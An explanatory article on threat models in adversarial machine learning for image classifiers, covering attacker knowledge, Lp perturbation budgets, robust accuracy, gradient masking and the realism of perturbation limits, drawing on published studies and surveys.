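# Threat models in adversarial machine learning: attacker knowledge and perturbation limits

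## What does a threat model specify, and why does a robustness claim need one?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label, such as "panda". The best classifiers are neural networks, but pixel changes that people can hardly see can make them mislabel a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed such changes for photographs that a network had labelled correctly. The network labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known example by shifting the values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The network's output went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to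 the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the picture.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. A perturbation is the change that an attacker makes to an existing input. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for imperceptibly altered images, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines it by a small change. The broader definition used here follows *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences. It also covers a spam email or a malicious program that an attacker has completely rewritten.

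A model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers under attack, so whether it is robust depends on the attack. Researchers in adversarial machine learning therefore set the conditions of the test in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Writers on catastrophic AI risk often use the same phrase for a story of how AI might cause a disaster.

### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

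Attacks are usually divided by goal into untargeted and targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. With ten classes, nine labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so the targeted attack is harder. How much harder depends on the label, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tests targeted attacks against a random wrong label, the easiest wrong label and the hardest.

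Other goals fit neither description neatly. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) includes merely lowering the classifier's confidence, and creating a meaningless pattern of speckles that the classifier labels as a digit. In applied security, only one kind of error may matter. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that are classified as benign, and an attacker gains little from the opposite mistake.

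The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its defence in full, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see some form of output.

The attacker's capabilities are the hardest part of a threat model to specify. No defence against adversarial examples can guarantee robustness to an unrestricted attacker, who could flip bits in the stored parameters, plant a backdoor during training, or alter an image until it shows something else. The threat model therefore allows the attacker to change only the inputs of a trained model, and limits those changes. For images, the limit is nearly always on the size of the perturbation, on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true label.

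Other kinds of input need other limits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They assumed that an attacker can add content to such a file but cannot feasibly remove it, and that adding content may change several of the measured features at once. Such a limit restricts the direction of a change as well as its size.

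The scheme took shape over about a decade. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes, with a network intrusion detector as their running example:

- influence: whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only probes the trained system;
- specificity: whether the attacker cares about one particular data point or would settle for any of a broad class;
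- security violation: whether intrusions slip through, or errors pile up until the system becomes unusable.

Barreno and colleagues called the narrow end of the second axis "targeted". This can confuse modern readers, because the term referred to the choice of input, not the choice of wrong label. Barreno and colleagues did not make the attacker's knowledge an axis, and they assumed, as standard security practice, that everyone knows the learning algorithm.

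Biggio and colleagues then described the adversary by goal, knowledge and capability. In *SoK*, a survey meant to systematise the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) treated knowledge as part of capabilities and added the attack surface, the points between sensor and final action where someone could interfere. They also stated that a system's security is always relative to the attacker's goals and capabilities it is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues returned to goals, knowledge and capabilities in 2019, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) adopted their division in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a large comparison of attacks and defences on images.

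The change in the scheme's purpose matters more than the rearranged headings. Barreno and colleagues used it to classify attacks, while Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, stating the conditions under which the defence is meant to hold.

### Why the conditions have to be stated

A claim that a classifier is "robust to adversarial examples" can't be usefully tested without a threat model. If a critic alters some pixels and gets a wrong label, the developers can reply that they never meant alterations of that kind. They can say the same to every later critic, so no experiment ever counts against the claim. If the critic instead takes the claim to cover every possible input, they can refute it by greying out the whole picture, but they learn nothing about the classifier. Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, proposed defences are often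 "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable".

A robustness claim needs a threat model even when there is no real attacker. Some researchers study adversarial examples to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, or to compare machines with people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the first purpose with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has slightly under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who searches for one deliberately has a far better chance. The threat model defines "the worst case" by specifying which cases to consider. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes the attacker as hypothetical and treats whether the threat model is realistic as a separate issue.

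A critic who wants to refute a robustness claim must stay within its stated limits. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence whose designers claim that it withstands any perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5. An attacker must stay within that length to break it. A critic who instead keeps every pixel value within 0.1 of the original, without limiting total length, may well find inputs that the model mislabels. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful research that may show the defence has little practical worth, but they do not count it as a break, because the designers never claimed to withstand perturbations beyond their limit. Critics can still object that a claim is too narrow to be useful, even if they have not refuted it.

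Readers can easily miss how narrow a robustness claim is. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models and listed the conditions each was designed for. Among models built for the same set of small photographs, some were trained against changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value and others against changes of up to 2/255. When they varied the limit, the order of the defences sometimes changed, with one ahead under small perturbations and another under larger ones. A ranking of defences is therefore incomplete unless it states the perturbation limit.

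### Measuring a perturbation

To put a number on "small", write the original picture as a list x of n values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the altered picture as x′. The perturbation is the list of differences, v = x′ − x. Nearly all the work on images measures it with an Lp norm:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest difference increasingly determines the result, and the limit, L∞, is the largest change to any one value. L0 is the number of values that differ. It is called a norm only loosely, since the formula is undefined at p = 0. Carlini and Wagner use a slightly different convention for colour pictures, counting altered pixels, each made up of three values, instead of individual values.

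The threat model then fixes a perturbation budget, ε, and the attacker may submit any x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The value of ε depends on the pixel scale. An L∞ budget of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 is a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use, so confusing the two scales misstates the budget by a factor of 255.

Goodfellow and colleagues favoured L∞ because an 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation that changes every value by less than that. They also showed how such small changes can add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of m. An attacker who raises every input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, shifts the score by εmn. The L∞ size of the perturbation is ε however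 many inputs there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n, and images have thousands of inputs. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

The precision argument covers only budgets of about one step in 255. The justification for the larger budgets now in use is that a person would still give the altered picture the same label. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for all three norms but declined to say which was best, and they thought none matched human perception perfectly.

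### Two measures of robustness

Given a model f, a distance D and a loss L that grows as the output gets worse, Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

The formula averages, over pictures x with true labels y, the highest loss L that a permitted alteration can cause. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of pictures for which some permitted alteration makes the model give a wrong label. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this share. It can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that the model labels correctly, because the attacker may also leave a picture alone.

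The alternative needs no budget. It is the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

Here A is the set of inputs that count as a success for the attacker, which are those the model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, those it gives the chosen label. In the untargeted version, a picture the model already gets wrong contributes a distance of zero. A few very sturdy pictures can raise the average enough to hide many fragile ones. Dong and colleagues kept more of the information by plotting accuracy against every value of ε. Given the smallest perturbation for each picture, one can draw that curve by counting, at each ε, how many pictures need more than ε.

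Both definitions require finding the single worst or nearest input, which is impossible to do by checking every candidate. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may take 17 different levels, there are about 10^3,780 candidates. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, that exact robust accuracy under an Lp budget is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known.

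Researchers instead search for an alteration that causes an error. A typical attack computes which small change to each value would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the picture back within the budget if necessary, and repeats. Because the loss has dips and plateaus, the search can stall where a better one would continue. An altered picture that the model misclassifies is proof of an error, but such a picture may exist even when the search doesn't find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the smallest successful perturbation that an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest that exists.

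Testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's robustness by a little or a lot. The top-ranked model on RobustBench in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under the benchmark's standard set of attacks. One further attack lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%. Defensive distillation, a training method from the mid-2010s, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later wrote stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues left them out of the benchmark because these bounds are often far below the true value.

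Testing a classifier with random noise cannot replace searching for perturbations that make it fail. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. People could hardly read the results, but a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, computed for particular models, reduced those models' accuracy to zero.

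### A worked example

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Croce and colleagues test classifiers on it and rank them separately for an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5.

Under the L∞ budget, every pixel value can change by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

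That is more than three times what the L2 budget allows. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change at most 254 values by 8 levels each. The same attacker could instead change a single value by 127 levels, for example from 120 to 247, which is far more than the L∞ budget allows.

| Change to the picture | L0 (values changed) | L2 | L∞ | Within L∞ budget of 8/255? | Within L2 budget of 0.5? |
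|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 | yes | no |
| One value moves by 127 levels | 1 | 0.498 | 0.498 | no | yes |
| Every value moves by 2 levels | 3,072 | 0.43 | 0.008 | yes | yes |

Neither budget contains the other, so a defence that holds under one may fail under the other without contradiction. The same applies to the imaginary dispute in Carlini and colleagues. On a picture of this size, a critic who changes every value by 0.1 produces a perturbation with a length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit of 1.5.

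A complete threat model for a CIFAR-10 classifier might be as follows. The attacker starts with a photograph from the test set and wants the classifier to give it any wrong label. The attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and every detail of the defence. After training, the attacker may change each of the photograph's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, keeping it between 0 and 1, but may not change the training data, the stored parameters or the surrounding software. Anyone can disprove a claim of 60% robust accuracy under this threat model by finding permitted changes that reduce the classifier's accuracy on the test photographs below 60%.

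## How much should the attacker be assumed to know?

In the sample threat model for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker has full knowledge. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers often assume full knowledge, more to test a defence than to predict who will attack it.

### From full access to none

AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), the US standards agency's reference work on attacks against machine learning, defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send queries, which are inputs submitted to observe the model's output. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. Research papers use the terms more loosely, and usually call an attacker who has the parameters white-box even without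 the training data.

The main advantage of white-box access is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change with each value in the picture. An attack that increases the loss in small steps needs a new gradient at each step. Anyone who has the parameters can compute all 3,072 entries of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 picture in a single backward pass through the network.

An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate the gradient instead. A crude method is to submit the picture twice for each pixel value, once with the value raised slightly and once with it lowered, and compare the scores. Doing this for all 3,072 values takes 6,144 queries for a single step of the attack. Practical score-based attacks use fewer queries, for example by changing many values at once in random directions.

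If the system returns only a label, most small changes to the input don't alter the output. The Boundary Attack, the first method for this setting, starts from an input that the model already mislabels. It then takes random steps along the border between the wrong and right labels towards the original picture, discarding any step that brings back the right label. Carlini and colleagues report that its perturbations are often about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but it needs far more queries.

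A limit on queries can therefore stop an attack that would otherwise succeed, though attacks now need far fewer queries than they once did. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues considered it normal for a black-box attack to take more than 100,000 queries. In 2025, NIST reported that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

An attacker who cannot query the target model beforehand can still mount a transfer attack. They train or download a substitute model, use white-box methods to craft adversarial examples against it, and submit those examples to the target. This works because examples that fool one model often fool another, even when the models differ in architecture and training data. Examples that fool several substitutes at once are more likely to transfer.

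### Which knowledge helps most

An attacker described as "black-box" may still know a great deal. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) split what an attacker knows into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. When they applied these categories to a well-known paper by Madry and colleagues, they found that its "black-box" attackers had the defender's training data and original training procedure, and in two of three cases the exact architecture as well.

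Fenaux and Kerschbaum also gathered 83 attack papers from 2022 onwards and compared results from the most relevant. On undefended classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack that used only the predicted labels raised the error rate to 99.5%. One that used scores reached 98.5%, and attacks that used the model's parameters reached between 96% and 100%. Knowing an undefended model's parameters therefore adds almost nothing if the attacker can query it freely. Error rates for transfer attacks varied much more, from 19% to 93%.

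Training data seems to matter most to an attacker who cannot query the model. On CIFAR-10, a transfer attack without the training data or anything similar caused a 47% error rate, while two attacks with such data caused 87% and 93%. The comparison is rough because the 47% figure comes from a custom-built target model. An attacker who already has the model's parameters gains little from the data.

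Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, and point to defended CIFAR-10 models, where transfer and white-box attacks had similar success. The transfer attack caused 42.5% errors on average over five defended models (the paper prints 47.5%, but its five figures average 42.5%), and two white-box attacks caused about 42%. These similar averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the white-box attacks were tested on a different and larger group of models. The transfer results also varied. Four of the five models had error rates between 41% and 52%, but the fifth, which Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, had only 21.6%, and it already got 12.9% of unaltered pictures wrong. Knowledge of the model may therefore still help an attacker a lot against a good defence.

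### The case for assuming full knowledge

Cryptographers have long advised defenders not to rely on hiding information that would help attackers. Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and hold that the attacker should be assumed to know the defence algorithm even in a black-box threat model.

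They do let the defender keep a small secret, like the key to a cipher, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker can't extract it by sending queries. Random noise drawn afresh for every input meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every model output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

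A model's parameters are a poor secret by the same conditions. Replacing them means training a new model, which will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker who can query the model can also train a substitute on its outputs, and the substitute doesn't have to match the original exactly to be useful for an attack.

Carlini and colleagues also reject threat models in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. They consider resisting such an attacker a bare minimum that does not predict how the defence will fare against later attacks. They insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so an attack that fails against a new defence may only need adjusting.

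The adjustments can be simple. Suppose a defence first cleans the picture with a rounding step that has no useful gradient. The attacker still runs the step to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if the step changed nothing. This is a fair approximation because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original. If the defence adds fresh random noise instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

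A defence against unaware attackers has some value when attackers must act before the defender does, a condition that Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. The defender can then collect the attackers' inputs and train on them. Spam filtering is a repeated contest of this kind, and a detector of known attacks might work there until the spammers change their methods. Carlini and Wagner showed that such detectors fail as permanent defences but, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, did not discuss whether they would be useful as temporary ones. A paper that proposes a detector should at least state whether it offers a permanent or a temporary defence.

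### When the stronger attacker appears weaker

Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests partly because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one. In principle this must be true. An attacker who knows everything can ignore what they know and run any black-box attack. If R_W and R_B are a model's true robust accuracies against the best possible white-box and black-box attacks, with the same goal and perturbation budget, then

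$$R_W \le R_B$$

But tests give only an upper bound R̂_W on R_W, and this bound may well be higher than R_B. A measured white-box accuracy of 70% therefore does not guarantee 70% accuracy against black-box attackers.

The usual culprit is gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples. An invented case shows how little it takes. A classifier with two labels computes a gap z between the score of the right label and the score of the wrong one, and it answers correctly whenever z is positive. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of the loss with respect to z has size

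$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

For a picture with z = 2, the slope is about 0.12, which is large enough for an attack to follow. Suppose a "defence" multiplies z by 100. The sign of the gap doesn't change, so the classifier gives every picture the same label as before, and every adversarial example that worked before still works. But the slope at z = 200 is about 10^−87, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, so it doesn't change the picture.

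Suppose a tester now tries several attacks on 1,000 pictures, all with the same perturbation budget.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Pictures still labelled correctly | Apparent robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 900 | 90% |
| Gradient attack through the defence | white-box | 700 | 70% |
| Transfer attack from a separately trained model | no queries | 400 | 40% |
| Gradient attack with the multiplication removed | white-box, adaptive | 50 | 5% |

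The first gradient attack succeeds only on pictures whose gap was already tiny. A tester who stopped there would report 70% robust accuracy. The transfer attack does better, even though it requires far less knowledge and uses no gradient from the defended model. Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for cases where a defence appears stronger against a more powerful attacker. It always means that the test of the powerful attacker was incomplete, because that attacker could have used the weaker attacker's method. Here the transfer result proves that white-box robust accuracy is at most 40%.

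The tester can lower that bound without running a new attack by counting a picture as broken if either the transfer attack or the first gradient attack broke it. If the gradient attack broke 60 pictures that the transfer attack missed, 340 remain unbroken, or 34%. The adaptive attack then lowers the figure to 5%.

Inversions can appear in other comparisons too. Gilmer and colleagues cite a paper that reported higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, although untargeted attacks are easier. Carlini and colleagues list further warning signs, including a success rate that falls as the perturbation budget grows and an attack that never succeeds even with an unlimited budget.

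Passing these checks proves little, because defences that use randomness often defeat gradient-free attacks. A weak white-box test and a weak black-box test can therefore give similar robustness figures that are both far too high.

### How reliable are evaluations now?

By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than reported. Two studies produced most of these findings. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors, and Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on obscured gradients. A later study broke thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020. According to the same 2026 paper, no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

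Testing has become more standardised since then. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts how AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning, sharply lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. NIST lists adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, among the few approaches that have held up. The scores of well-studied adversarially trained models, such as the RobustBench leader of 2021, now seem fairly stable.

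Robustness measurements can be less reliable when a defence is new or unusual, or when an attack is badly written. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks, with 100% meaning no gap. One strong attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often came from small details, such as the loss function or the number of restarts. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with what they believe is the same attack and publish very different robust accuracies.

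Gradient masking can also arise without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers of ballot marks that were so confident after ordinary training that their gradients were computed as zero. The cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, as in the invented case above, and a modified loss function avoided the problem.

Testers can tell gradient masking from real robustness by comparing different kinds of attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used a substitute's gradients. Another lost only a little accuracy under all these attacks. Its own gradients gave the strongest attack or nearly so, as expected if those gradients were sound, although substitute gradients sometimes worked better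 at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, still lists gradient masking as unresolved. Some defences use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean pictures, and testers had computed the gradients through that model incorrectly. Certain settings of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, also caused masking and inflated its scores, so adversarial training needs checking too, even though it is the most trusted family of defences.

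Privacy researchers have made the same mistake with some defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the designers of these defences had changed the gradients but kept testing with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations to the attacks exposed substantially more leakage.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

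Assuming an all-knowing attacker helps find weaknesses but can overstate the risk. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, so a company whose model outsiders cannot inspect, and which answers only a few queries per customer, might accept more everyday errors to stop an attacker it will never face. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a spam detector whose attackers have no access to the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

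Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack with altered inputs in 4.1% of cases (about 11 respondents), and for a black-box attack in 34.6%.

Grosse and colleagues also asked survey respondents how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

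| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Companies thus tended to allow no queries, very few or an unlimited number, while most of the attacks were designed for the range in between. Grosse and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are too generous to the attacker, and they call for more work on transfer attacks and attacks with fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is real but easy to overstate, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and 24.1% of respondents reported either a limit of at least 1,000 queries or no limit.

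The white-box figure may also understate what attackers can learn. Almost half of the respondents said they fine-tune a third-party model, which means training it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it as a close substitute for the target without seeing the target's final parameters.

Grosse and colleagues recruited survey respondents partly through personal contacts and online communities, in English, and Europe is overrepresented. About a quarter of the respondents left some questions unanswered. The answers, which date from 2023, describe only the access that practitioners know about, so the true exposure may be higher. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) reported a newer survey in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but they asked only 12 professionals, and they asked about concern over attacks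 rather than what outsiders can access.

Even an accurate figure for attackers' current access would be an unreliable basis for a defence. A company can impose or lift a query limit in an afternoon, and Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on settings that can change when assessing security.

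## Do limits on perturbation size describe any real attacker?

Few real attackers have full knowledge, but researchers assume it as a precaution. A limit on perturbation size may instead understate the threat, because it forbids changes that a real attacker may be free to make. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on defences against size-limited perturbations. Many of the papers never stated their conditions clearly, but nearly all ran their tests in the same way. Under these "standard rules", the attacker receives a random input from the data, may change it only within an Lp-norm limit, and wins if the model then makes an error. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face such limits and found no convincing example.

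They criticise only papers that give security as their motive, and they exempt some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion.

### Five action spaces

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker is able and allowed to submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five types of action space, which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting input and in what the final input must still look like or do.

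| Action space | Starting point | Limit on the final input | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given | people cannot tell it from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given | it still shows the same content | a pirate streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | free | it seems genuine to a person | a banned visitor disguises their face to pass cameras while guards watch |
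| Content-constrained input | free | it carries a certain payload | a spammer gets an advertisement past a filter |
| Unconstrained input | free | none | a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Someone pirating a boxing match has little need to keep changes to the video small, because viewers who want to watch for free will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer has no original to stay close to and can write the whole message from scratch.

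A less noticeable attack often has some advantage, such as staying undetected for longer. But if an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues therefore treat indistinguishability as useful to the attacker but not required, though they acknowledge that someone may yet find a case that requires it.

Their own scenarios are only sketches, and some need extra assumptions. For instance, a hidden command to a voice assistant needs to sound innocent only when someone is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

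### The stop sign and the easiest attack

Defence papers often cite an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether someone who wanted to cause a crash would choose this method. Designing a subtle pattern takes expertise and effort, and the pattern may fail in different light or from a different angle. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the classifier is then certain to miss it.

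Wind blows signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even when nobody attacks it, and a car that can do so should also be in less danger when it misreads one. Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

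Other popular examples also fail to describe an attacker who has to keep the perturbation small. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could design an adversarial number plate, but a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would stop both the software and the people who review the footage from reading the plate. An intruder who has to pass both a face scanner and a guard needs a disguise that fools both.

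### Perturbation size and human perception

Even if attackers had to avoid notice, an Lp budget would poorly describe what they can do. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible. But where a black pixel is next to a white one, the shift changes a value by 255 levels, about 32 times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

A limit on perturbation size can also permit changes that everyone would notice. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. They then added random noise of the same Euclidean (L2) length to the original photograph, and the noise was imperceptible. An L2 limit that allows one of these changes allows both, although only the pineapple changes the correct label.

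They tested the consequences on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They altered images of one digit, within an L∞ limit of 0.4, to make them resemble another. A program made 100 such images, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of them. At least 70% of those asked agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

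The images exposed a problem with a defence that was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change within the budget. The defended model kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish useful robustness because it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

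A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite label-changing perturbations at 16/255, which can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and at 25/255, which misled human labellers on CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is therefore probably too small to change an image's correct label.

A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, so anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture.

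### Attacks that ignore the budget

Gilmer and colleagues also tested an attacker who must preserve an image's content but may otherwise change it freely. They attacked the MNIST defence of Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ budget of 0.3. Their attack could change the background in any way but left every pixel within two steps of the pen stroke unchanged. People could still read the digits, but the model's robust accuracy was 0%.

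A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the model's parameters, architecture or training data, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

The published claim covered only changes of up to 0.3, so neither attack refutes it, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the defence to fail. But the result shows that a larger limit would not solve the problem, because the background changes were so big that any limit allowing them would also allow images of other digits.

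### Unaltered inputs and lost accuracy

Some attacks need no perturbation. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs, did something similar for fun and posted their successes on Twitter.

A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. The undefended CIFAR-10 model listed on RobustBench mislabels 5.22% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker who submits them at random needs about 19 on average to find an error. Madry and colleagues' defended model mislabels 12.86%, which reduces the average to about 8. The attack is useful only to someone who doesn't mind which input succeeds, such as a troll trying to post any offensive picture, and not to an intruder who has to get one particular face past a camera.

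Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should assume any loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagrees in a subsection of the same paper. He argues that standard test sets often don't reflect the conditions in which a model will be used, and that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A one-step gradient attack produces only one altered version of each picture, a negligible fraction of all possible inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify it. Goodfellow would decide how much clean accuracy to give up by estimating how often attackers will be present.

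That estimate can be compared with a break-even point. Suppose a share q of inputs comes from attackers who use the full budget. A model with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R is then right on a share (1 − q)C + qR of all inputs. If the undefended model has accuracies C₀ and R₀ and the defended one has C₁ and R₁, the defence comes out ahead when

$$q > \frac{C_0 - C_1}{(C_0 - C_1) + (R_1 - R_0)}$$

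The defence is easier to justify when it lowers clean accuracy only a little and raises robust accuracy a lot. The formula weights all errors equally and assumes that attackers stay within the perturbation budget. If attackers redraw the background instead, R₁ may be no higher than R₀, in which case the defence is never worth using.

Gilmer and colleagues took their example from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The method in that paper extends adversarial training by also rewarding the model for giving similar raw scores to a picture and its altered version. On ImageNet, with targeted attacks and an L∞ budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 27.9%, against 0.7% for an undefended model. Gilmer and colleagues put the break-even point at 7.1% of inputs. Given the 27.2-point gain in robust accuracy, this implies a loss of about 2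 points in clean accuracy.

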